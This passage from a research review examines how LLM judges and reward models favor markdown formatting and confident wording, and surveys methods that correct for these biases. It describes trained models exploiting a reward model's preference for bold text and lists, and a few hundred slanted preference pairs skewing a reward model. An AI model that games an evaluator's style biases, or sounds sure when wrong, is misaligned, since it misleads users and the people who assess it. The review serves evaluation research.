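| Trusted labels | Adjustment kept when it should be | Adjustment kept when it should not be | Share of best answers recovered when style is unrelated to quality |
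|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 of 6,000 decisions | 67% |
| 10 | 34% | None | 70% |
| 20 | 49% | None | 73% |
| 40 | 59% | None | 76% |
| 60 | 51% | None | 74% |

With ten or more labels, the test never kept a harmful adjustment. But the 6,000 decisions are not independent, because they reuse the same 60 sets. If we count each set once, zero failures in 60 gives a 95% interval for the true failure rate that extends up to 6.0%.

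The test is much worse at recognizing helpful adjustments, rejecting 41% of them even with 40 labels. Always adjusting the sets in which style was unrelated to quality would have recovered 85% of the best answers, compared with 76% using the test. The test therefore suits an evaluator who would rather miss a chance to improve a ranking than risk making it worse.

Forty labels from a strong model judge cost about $0.14 at July 2026 prices, ten times the $0.014 cost of judging one set with GPT-4o-mini. If the test result applies to 100 similar sets, the labels raise the total cost by only about a tenth. GPT-5.1 recovered 93% of the best answers in a set for about $0.28, while GPT-4o-mini recovered 89% with the adjustment. This comparison slightly favors GPT-4o-mini because it assumes that the test result supports keeping the adjustment.

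The prices also apply only if a strong judge can provide the trusted labels. If the strong judge favors elaborate answers as the cheap judge does, their agreement will make a real bias look like quality. Human labels have the same weakness when the people who provide them like the feature under test, so a fact-check is safer when the evaluation is meant to measure accuracy.

### Other methods that adjust for form

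Several other recent methods combine model judges with extra information, but only some adjust for the form of an answer. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) extends paired rendering to panels of model judges. A panel is meant to cancel out individual errors, but this fails if most judges favor the same formatting. Shin and Sala prove that the judges' scores alone can't show whether a shared pattern reflects quality or presentation, no matter how many answers the panel scores.

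To separate presentation effects from quality, the method changes the formatting, wordiness or order of some answers and has the same judges score both versions. The differences show which combinations of scores move when only presentation changes. The method shrinks those combinations, then weights the judges so that the final score varies as much as possible between answers and as little as possible between two versions of the same answer.

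VoirDire beat the other ways of combining judges on 11 of 12 datasets. On Chatbot Arena votes, it predicted the human choice 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the best alternative. The panels consisted of small open-weight models. The method still depends on human labels, because Shin and Sala used labeled examples to choose which alterations to include and how strongly to correct for them.

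The correction also seems less specific than its design suggests. Shin and Sala calibrated the panel on answers with decorative formatting, such as icons, and tested it on answers with added references. This kept between 91% and 103% of the benefit of calibrating on answers with added references. Judges that react to one superficial change apparently react to others in much the same way. This helps an evaluator who can't list every nuisance variable, but makes it harder to tell which one the method has removed.

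Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to correct the scores of a panel of judges without any altered answers or labels. They look for a few hidden factors that move many judges' scores together and, by default, treat the strongest as quality. They don't measure form, so the adjustment depends entirely on picking the right factor. If nearly every judge strongly prefers long answers, the strongest factor could be length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the default might fail.

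*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for form only where model judges and people differ. Its regression treats a model judge's score as the rescaled human score plus terms for features such as length, bold text and sentiment. On 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, all six judges gave more weight to bold text and less to length than people did. The length result is compatible with AlpacaEval, because a judge can favor long answers and still favor them less than people do.

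The regression doesn't remove preferences that people and judges share, which is appropriate for predicting human votes but a serious limitation for measuring accuracy. Maia Polo and colleagues describe their coefficients as associations, not causal effects, because they didn't vary the features. Most of the improvement in prediction came from rescaling the judges' scores, with or without the style terms.

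### Methods that leave form out

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, correct an LLM judge's individual verdicts without measuring any presentation feature. They use a reward model's internal representations to describe how each winning answer differs from the losing one. If the difference doesn't resemble those in a set of human-verified verdicts, they reverse the judge's choice. With Mistral 7B as the judge, agreement with people rose by 8 to 26 percentage points across six types of question. With Llemma 7B, a mathematics model, agreement fell by 12 points on one type.

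Their theory assumes that presentation and quality correspond to nearly perpendicular directions in the reward model's representation. This resembles the assumption that plain and elaborate answers are equally good on average, and it can fail for the same reason. If a reward model has learned to associate formatting with good answers, the two directions may not be close to perpendicular.

More flexible statistics don't solve the problem either. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, replace the Bradley–Terry formula with machine-learning predictions of each vote, then use the actual votes to correct the predictions' errors. In simulations with 1,000 prompts, their 95% intervals for average win rates contained the true value 94% of the time, compared with 17% without the correction. But their Chatbot Arena regression used only the prompt's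 wording and an estimate of its toxicity, with no information about the form of the answers, so any effect of formatting on the votes stayed in the scores.

#### Correcting a judge's error rates

Another group of methods uses a small sample of human labels to correct for a model judge's overall error rate. Such corrections are often necessary. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68.34% of comparisons, and proposes using the judge only where a classifier predicts it will agree with people. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) combines judge predictions with human votes when the evaluator chooses each new pair of models based on earlier results. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tests several corrections on three pairs of models from Chatbot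 Arena, using human labels for 10% of the comparisons, or about 40 to 50 per pair.

One such correction uses two error rates. Suppose the labeled sample shows that the judge picks model A in 80% of the comparisons where people prefer A and in 30% of those where people prefer B. If people prefer A in a share p of all comparisons, the judge will pick A in a share

0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

If the judge picks A 55% of the time, p must be 50%, and the apparent lead disappears.

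The correction fails if the judge's error rates change. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that differences in length or style between the labeled sample and the new data could cause this. Suppose a new version of model A uses much more formatting, which makes the judge choose A more often but doesn't affect people's choices. People still prefer A half the time, but the judge now picks it in 90% of the comparisons where they prefer A and in 50% of those where they prefer B. The judge therefore picks A in 70% of all comparisons. The old formula converts this to a human preference of 80%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 70% was.

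An evaluator can avoid this error by drawing the labeled sample at random from the new comparisons. The corrected figure then estimates how people would vote, including any votes they give for formatting.

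## Markdown preference in model judges and reward models

Soumik also gave the five model judges from the order experiment pairs of texts with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose, and four of the judges strongly preferred markdown. The usual remedies often brought the judges closer to human verdicts but did little to weaken that preference.

### The same content in markdown and in prose

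Soumik's test has 50 questions, ten on each of five topics. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced one answer in markdown and one with the same content in plain prose. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could pick either answer or declare a tie. The markdown score has the same form as Soumik's score for order bias:

b = (share of verdicts for markdown) − (share of verdicts for prose).

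A judge that ignores formatting should score about zero. If a tie counts as half a choice for each side, a score of b corresponds to a skew rate of (1 + b) / 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of +0.76 corresponds to a skew rate of 88%, and GPT-4o's +0.10 to 55%.

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math and reasoning | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
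| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |
| All topics | +0.76 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.10 |

GPT-4o looks nearly neutral overall partly because it leaned toward markdown for factual questions and toward prose for creative writing. Every judge favored markdown least in creative writing, although each topic has only ten questions. Soumik suggests that headings, lists and code blocks may make technical answers easier to read. If so, part of the preference for markdown is a reasonable judgment about usefulness.

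### Two human readers

To check whether people share the preference, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs and picked the answer they would rather read and use. They chose markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

With sixty verdicts, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the human rate could be anywhere from 44% to 70%. That range includes 50%, so the sample is too small to show whether even these two readers preferred markdown. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as two people choosing at random.

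The sample is large enough to show that the Gemini models and Claude favored markdown more than these two readers did. Llama is harder to compare with the readers because it declared a tie on about a quarter of the pairs, while they never did. Counting each tie as half a choice for markdown raises Llama's rate to 85%, close to Claude's.

However, two people can't represent readers in general, especially when one of them designed the study. The margin of error covers chance variation in their verdicts but not differences between them and other readers. The votes on Chatbot Arena and Compar:IA are better evidence that people's preference is mild, since the formatting coefficients were small once the regressions controlled for length and other features.

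### Agreement with people and preference for markdown

Soumik compared several remedies, including these five:

- **Rubric:** the judge scores each answer for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning.
- **Step-by-step reasoning:** the judge writes out an analysis before giving a verdict.
- **Swapping:** the judge sees both orders, and a disagreement counts as a tie.
- **Repeated judging:** the judge gives three verdicts at different levels of randomness, and the majority wins.
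- **Combination:** the judge uses the rubric and step-by-step reasoning together, in both orders.

The table shows how often four of the remedies led to the same verdict as the human label on 400 pairs from MT-Bench.

| Judge | No remedy | Rubric | Step by step | Swapping | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% |
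| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 58.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 66.5% | 65.7% |

The combination raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both gains remain significant after correcting for the 20 pairings of judge and remedy tested. Agreement hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. On LLMBar, where a tie is always wrong, the combination lowered Llama's agreement from 66.5% to 53.5%. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement there from 74% to 87%.

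The effects on the markdown score were quite different. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Swapping changed it by no more than 0.06. The combination lowered it from 0.76 to 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.40 to 0.35 for Llama, but raised it from 0.68 to 0.73 for Claude. With the combination, Claude's verdicts moved much closer to people's, while its preference for markdown became, if anything, slightly stronger. The MT-Bench answers differ in content, so a judge can get better at assessing content and still favor markdown when the content is equal.

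Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct for a markdown preference, because a judge that favors markdown picks the same answer in both orders, leaving no disagreement to score as a tie. Repeated judging doesn't remove the preference either, since it averages out only random errors. If a judge picks markdown 80% of the time, the majority of three independent verdicts will pick it about 90% of the time. A rubric that gives points for clarity may even lead the judge to reward headings.

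Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging, or telling the judge to disregard formatting.

### Formatting preferences in 2024

The preference was already strong in earlier judges. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared winning and losing answers in several preference datasets. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, winning answers more often had bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative opening such as "Sure." GPT-4's verdicts showed most of these patterns more strongly. GPT-4 also favored emoji and links, while people did not. These comparisons don't control for content, but the human result for emoji fits the near-zero coefficient LMArena later found.

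Zhang and colleagues then ran a paired test. For each feature, they took 200 answers that had it, removed the feature, and asked judges to compare each original with its edited version. The table gives the skew rates, with ties counted as half. The last three rows are for reward models.

| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
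| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% | 87% | 89% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% | 27% | 29% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% | 65% | 60% |
| OffsetBias | 78% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 31% |

All four judges favored bold but disagreed about almost every other formatting feature. The results for links are harder to interpret, because removing a link may also remove information. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers trained further to remove several other biases. The extra training weakened its preference for bold but strengthened its preference for lists, so a reward model that passes tests for one presentation feature may still fail on another.

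### How little training data is enough

Some of the preference may come from pretraining text. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) points out that much of the best-structured writing online, such as software documentation, is in markdown. Developers who select training text for quality therefore also select for markdown. This could lead a model to associate markdown with good writing, but the evidence is indirect.

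Preference data can add to a reward model's bias toward markdown. Zhang and colleagues built a reward model training set with no bold text or lists, then added a few pairs that differed only in the winner having this formatting. The table shows how often the resulting reward models picked the formatted version.

| Share of slanted pairs added | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
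| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The slanted pairs in the last row number only in the hundreds. They have such a large effect because of how a reward model learns. Training minimizes

−ln σ(score of winner − score of loser).

In an ordinary pair, the winner may score higher for many reasons. In a slanted pair, the scores differ only by f, the extra score for formatting, so the loss is −ln σ(f) and can be reduced only by increasing f.

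The preference was also unusually easy to learn in this experiment, because the rest of the data contained no formatted answers that lost. In ordinary preference data, such answers would lower f, so the same number of slanted pairs would probably have a smaller effect. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) used a similar mixture and reported skew rates of 89.0% for bold and 92.5% for lists. But these figures are identical to ones in *From Lists to Emojis*, so they are not an independent replication.

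### Amplification in training

A language model can exploit a reward model's preference for formatting because adding bold is easier than improving an answer. The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n drafts and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose that 40% of drafts contain bold text and that the drafts are otherwise equally good. Even a tiny bonus for bold then means that a draft with bold text wins whenever there is at least one. With four drafts, this happens 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, of the time.

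The effect is smaller with real drafts because they also differ in content. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model trained on preference pairs biased toward bold and lists to choose among drafts. As the number of drafts grew, the share of chosen answers with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Training makes the change permanent. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the language model writes several drafts, and training makes the highest-scoring draft more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. Offline DPO uses only drafts from the starting model, while iterative DPO collects new drafts from the updated model after each round. In PPO, a reinforcement learning method, the reward model scores new answers throughout training. Zhang and colleagues applied all three methods to the same small model, which had rarely used bold. The last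 two columns give the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval and its accuracy on grade-school math problems.

| Training | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |

Offline DPO had little bold text to reinforce. If 0.4% of drafts contain bold, only about 2% of prompts will have at least one draft with bold among five. Iterative DPO and PPO can build on each small increase, because a model that uses more bold produces more drafts with bold for the reward model to score higher.

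The AlpacaEval win rate more than tripled under iterative DPO, while math accuracy rose by less than four points. Some of the win-rate gain could come from formatting, because AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, chose the bold version 90% of the time in the paired test, and the benchmark corrects only for length. The model may also have become better at following instructions, which the math test would not measure.

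Amplification can occur without planted data. Zhang and colleagues examined another team's model, which started from the same point and went through iterative DPO with a reward model trained on ordinary preference data. The resulting model used bold in 41.5% of its answers, more than any model in the table.

### Newer model judges

Soumik ran the judges between April and June 2025. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three newer judges on a different problem. They took 500 math questions, each with one right and one wrong solution, added headings and typeset equations to the wrong solution, and left the right one in plain text. The table shows how often each judge picked the right solution.

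| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning about formatting | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

With the ordinary prompt, formatting could have misled the judges on at most 2.4% to 8.8% of the pairs, and some of those errors were probably mistakes in math. Warning the judge about formatting didn't help, which casts some doubt on Soumik's suggestion to tell judges to disregard it. In the self-critique condition, the judge checked its own verdict for signs that formatting had influenced it and then decided again. This cut Gemma's errors from 44 to 22 but made a difference of only four pairs for Claude.

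These results don't contradict Soumik's. Formatting, like answer order, matters most in close comparisons. It may decide the comparison when two answers are equally good, but it rarely leads a judge to prefer an answer with an error the judge can check.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested cases between these extremes. They took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, then had a language model remove attractive formatting from the preferred answer and add it to the other. This change made 12% of Kimi K2's previously correct verdicts wrong, along with 14% of o4-mini's, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 42% of Qwen2.5-7B's. For four small models trained specifically as judges, the rates ranged from 36% to 62%.

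Not all of these reversals are due to formatting. Judges are somewhat inconsistent, and rewriting an answer can change more than its appearance. Across all the alterations that Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times but also from wrong to right 291 times. On the other hand, Zhou and colleagues kept only pairs for which Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better answer after the change. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest markdown score in Soumik's test, so this filter probably removed many of the pairs in which formatting was most persuasive.

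### Newer reward models

Better training data seems to make reward models less sensitive to formatting. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions of the Skywork reward model, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. The developers trained the newer version on a larger and more carefully selected set of preferences. Attractive formatting reversed 47% of the older version's correct verdicts but only 20% of the newer one's. On the original pairs, the two versions were almost equally accurate, at 81% and 82%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

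Other recent reward models still depend heavily on formatting. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested six on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers. The models averaged 88% accuracy when the right answer had the better formatting, 74% when both answers had the same formatting, and 46% when the wrong answer had the better formatting.

Sun and colleagues also tried to remove the preference without retraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. By comparing answers with and without markdown symbols, they found ten features that responded strongly and consistently to markdown. They set these features to zero while the reward model scored an answer. Average accuracy rose by 7.3 points when the wrong answer had the better formatting, fell by 5.1 when the right answer did, and fell by 1.0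 when the formatting was the same. The 42-point gap between the first two cases shrank by only about 12 points, so the method either missed part of the markdown preference or left other differences in style untouched.

A correction can also reverse the bias. When Sun and colleagues used features found in the Skywork reward model to correct another, Tulu, Tulu's accuracy rose from 34% to 62% when the wrong answer had the better formatting, but fell from 92% to 54% when the right answer did, so it now did better when the right answer was plainer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal for length in several leading reward models, whose developers had tried to remove a preference for long answers.

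Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edited only the last step of a reward model, which turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. They tested five reward models on Arena votes in which people chose the shorter answer and that answer had no more markdown than the other. Agreement with the voters rose from 33% to 51%. But a judge that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on this test, so the gain doesn't show that the edited models would predict ordinary votes better. The test also can't separate the effect of markdown from that of length.

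Developers who can retrain a reward model have more options. Zhang and colleagues first tried deleting every training pair that contained bold or lists. This eliminated the preference, but it removed 57% of the data, and accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. They then trained a reward model to give two scores, one for quality and one for formatting, and penalized any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. The quality score showed almost no preference for bold or lists, and accuracy was 72.8%.

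Like the style adjustment that Xu and colleagues tested, this method assumes that formatted answers are no better than plain ones on average. The accuracy test couldn't have shown that assumption to be false, because Zhang and colleagues had removed the pairs in which only one answer had bold or lists.

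## Confident wording and unnoticed errors

Deleting a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" changes an answer's claims, unlike deleting bold, because the hedge tells readers how far to trust what follows. Confident wording is useful when an answer is right and misleading when it is wrong. The main experiment on human readers suggests that people also notice fewer errors in answers that sound sure.

### Errors that crowdworkers missed

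Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had five models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They used a hidden instruction to set the tone. In one version, the model was to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic well. In another, it was to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Two more versions made the language simpler or more complex, and a baseline did not change the tone.

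This produced 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 5, a second group marked seven kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers sounded. The researchers instructed the second group to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

The table shows the share of answers with a factual error and the share that misrepresented something in the request, such as the article to be summarized. It leaves out refusals.

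| Instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Misrepresentations, crowdworkers | Misrepresentations, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The assertive answers were the least accurate according to the researchers' checks, but the most accurate according to the crowdworkers' reports. Even if every factual error the crowdworkers reported was real, they would have caught about 9% of the errors in assertive answers, compared with 21% in baseline answers and 57% in cautious ones.

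These figures come from small samples. The researchers' percentages correspond to about 14 factual errors in 57 assertive answers, 12 in 59 baseline answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones. By a rough calculation, the difference in how many errors went unreported between the assertive and cautious answers is larger than chance would usually produce. The smaller difference between the assertive and baseline answers could easily be due to chance.

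The difficulty of checking facts probably explains only part of why crowdworkers miss errors in assertive answers. Spotting repetition takes no outside knowledge, yet crowdworkers reported it in 1.2% of these answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different prompt. The workers marked these answers as factually wrong more often, although the facts in them were no worse. People's general impression of an answer seems to affect which errors they report. The workers also had a quick pace, with pay rates implying that a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for all seven kinds of error.

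#### What else the cautious instruction changed

The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Excluding refusals may have left the cautious group with easier prompts. The remaining answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. When asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious model said it didn't know much about it and described ordinary gin instead. The low error rate of cautious answers is therefore weak evidence that a cautious tone makes a model more accurate. Short answers are also easier to check, which may partly explain why crowdworkers did better on them.

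Across the answers, rated quality correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that the influence could run either way, since people may judge a good answer to be more assertive. The wording of the question may also have raised the correlation with assertiveness, because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and people are likely to be persuaded by answers they think are good.

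The crowdworkers saw two answers at a time but rated each one separately. The study doesn't report how often the more assertive answer in a pair got the higher rating, so the correlation can't be converted into a skew rate or an Elo advantage.

### Human choices and training

When choosing between answers, people seem to dislike hedging rather than favor emphasis. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined four preference datasets used to train an open reward model. Annotators chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text, which used phrases such as "I'm certain." They also chose plain text 9% more often than emphatic text.

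These comparisons don't control for content, and annotators may have had good reason to avoid hedged answers. When the same researchers asked nine models multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with 32% of those that expressed doubt.

Training on human preferences may make models sound more certain. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. Command 52B, which its developer had fine-tuned on preference scores without that kind of reinforcement learning, sounded less assertive. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways.

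*Relying on the Unreliable* makes a closer comparison, between versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 before and after such training. The original models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the trained versions did the reverse. The open reward model showed a similar preference on questions about capital cities, with average scores of 4.03 for plain wording, 0.82 for emphatic wording and −1.86 for hedged wording.

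Training data can also push a reward model toward hedging. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), one reward model learned from pairs in which the winning answers were longer and more hedged. The correlation between its preferences and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

### Hedging and model judges

Model judges penalize hedging even when the hedged answer is correct. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this on 823 instructions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. GPT-4o added expressions of doubt or certainty to the answers, and five judges compared them in both orders. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct answer.

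| Judge | Both plain | Correct answer hedged | Wrong answer hedged | Correct answer emphatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% | 70.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% | 67.4% |

When the correct answer was hedged, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by five points and Llama 3 8B's fell below chance. Making the correct answer more emphatic didn't improve accuracy. However, some of the added phrases were awkward. One answer stated that five seconds "is very confidently the same as" 5,000 milliseconds, which a judge could reasonably mark down as bad English.

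The penalty for hedging was large enough to reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o won 58.6% of comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, it won only 22.8%, a drop of about 272 Elo points.

In a related test, wording barely affected the accuracy of nine annotators who marked answers as correct or incorrect using a reference answer. They were 87.3% accurate on plain and emphatic wording and 87.0% accurate on hedged wording. The crowdworkers in the assertiveness experiment had no reference answer, which suggests that tone matters most when readers can't easily check the facts.

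#### Scores for job interviews

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, tested hedging in simulated job interviews. They wrote confident and hedged versions of answers to 100 interview questions, keeping the content the same. Seven language models scored the answers on a five-point scale. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, about 20% lower. As in the assertiveness experiment, the models scored each answer separately rather than choosing between two.

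The models' written reasons also differed. Llama 70B praised the clarity of the answers in 8 of 11 confident interviews and in none of the 11 hedged ones. The researchers chose hedges such as "I think" to sound like a manner of speaking, not a lack of knowledge, so a judge that treats them as admissions of ignorance is misreading them.

#### Pairwise tests from 2026

Some newer judges are fairly robust to confident wording. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* includes a test like its formatting test, with 351 pairs in which a language model made the better answer sound less confident and the worse one sound more confident. The change reversed 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, or about 18 of 306. The rates were 10.3% for o4-mini, 23.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 68.4% for Prometheus 7B, a small model trained specifically as a judge. Claude was much less sensitive to confident wording than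 to attractive formatting. As in the formatting test, filtering the pairs with Gemini 2.5 Pro may make all these rates too low.

The effect also depends on the prompt. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one answer sound more confident shifted the probability of the judges' verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points with the standard prompt. Two other ways of prompting the same judges produced shifts of 0 to 2 and 8 to 14 points.

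Reward models show the bias too. All five that Fein and colleagues tested preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

### What a confidence adjustment would need

The simplest way to adjust for confident wording would be to count words. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, subtract the number of uncertainty words, such as "perhaps," from the number of confidence words, such as "clearly," and divide by the length of the text. An evaluator could add the difference between two answers' scores to the Bradley–Terry regression, as LMArena did with its labels for emotional tone.

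But counting hedges and emphatic words is a poor way to measure how confident an answer sounds. A plain statement scores zero, between hedged and emphatic ones, yet readers take it as confident. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 people decided whether to rely on an AI's answers to difficult trivia questions. They relied on plain and emphatic answers about 90% of the time and on hedged ones about 10%.

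A trained measure can take context into account. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had people rate the assertiveness of 800 texts and trained models to predict the ratings. Their method had less than half the mean squared error of earlier measures.

#### Why correctness has to be included

Even a perfect measure of tone would not be enough to separate the effect of tone from that of correctness. Suppose a model hedges only when it is unsure. Its hedged answers are wrong more often and lose votes for that reason. A regression with a term for hedging but none for correctness will attribute some of those losses to hedging and correct for them, so the adjusted ranking will penalize the model too little for its errors. The regression also can't distinguish a model that hedges on its mistakes from one that hedges at random.

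Penalizing hedges during training has the same weakness. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training image-captioning models, reduces the reward by about 10% for each hedge beyond an allowance that grows with the caption's length. This discourages a model from hedging everything to score better with its judge, but hedges count the same whether or not the image is unclear.

Well-placed hedges help readers catch errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people reviewed a partner's moves in a puzzle game. They accepted 78.3% of the wrong moves when the partner's messages were generic, 57.1% when the messages were more descriptive, and 36.4% when they were hedged. Added detail may therefore explain part of the drop between generic and hedged messages.

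The useful quantity is therefore confidence relative to correctness. Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong one and finally a direct wrong one. The Brier score, a standard way to grade weather forecasts, turns this order into numbers. It is

(p − t)²,

where p is the probability that the wording conveys, and t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If direct wording conveys 90% confidence and hedged wording 60%, the scores are:

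| Answer | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Direct and right | 0.01 |
| Hedged and right | 0.16 |
| Hedged and wrong | 0.36 |
| Direct and wrong | 0.81 |

On average, a model gets its best score by conveying its true chance of being right, so it gains nothing by hedging everything.

To adjust a ranking of votes, the regression would need one term for correctness and separate terms for confidence in right and wrong answers:

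ln [P / (1 − P)] = β_A − β_B + γ₁(t_A − t_B) + γ₂(p_A t_A − p_B t_B) + γ₃[p_A(1 − t_A) − p_B(1 − t_B)].

The coefficient γ₃ estimates how many votes a model wins by sounding sure when it is wrong. The evaluator would remove that effect from each model's score but add back the effects of the other two terms, because accuracy and justified confidence are part of quality. This would stop the extra votes from raising a model's score but wouldn't penalize confident errors, so the evaluator might publish a Brier score alongside the ranking.

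The correctness labels would have to come from careful fact-checking. Ordinary crowdworkers would label many confident errors as correct, and the regression would then attribute the votes for those errors to justified confidence. Many prompts also have no correct answer, and a long answer may hedge one claim while stating ten others flatly. Even with good labels, the evaluator should check the estimates using pairs of answers that differ only in how confidently they are worded.

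#### Corrections in reward models and leaderboards

Fein and colleagues tried to correct reward models by comparing each model's internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, then removing the difference before the model calculated its score. Afterward, the models still preferred direct answers on questions where they could identify the correct answer, but preferred hedged answers where they couldn't. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

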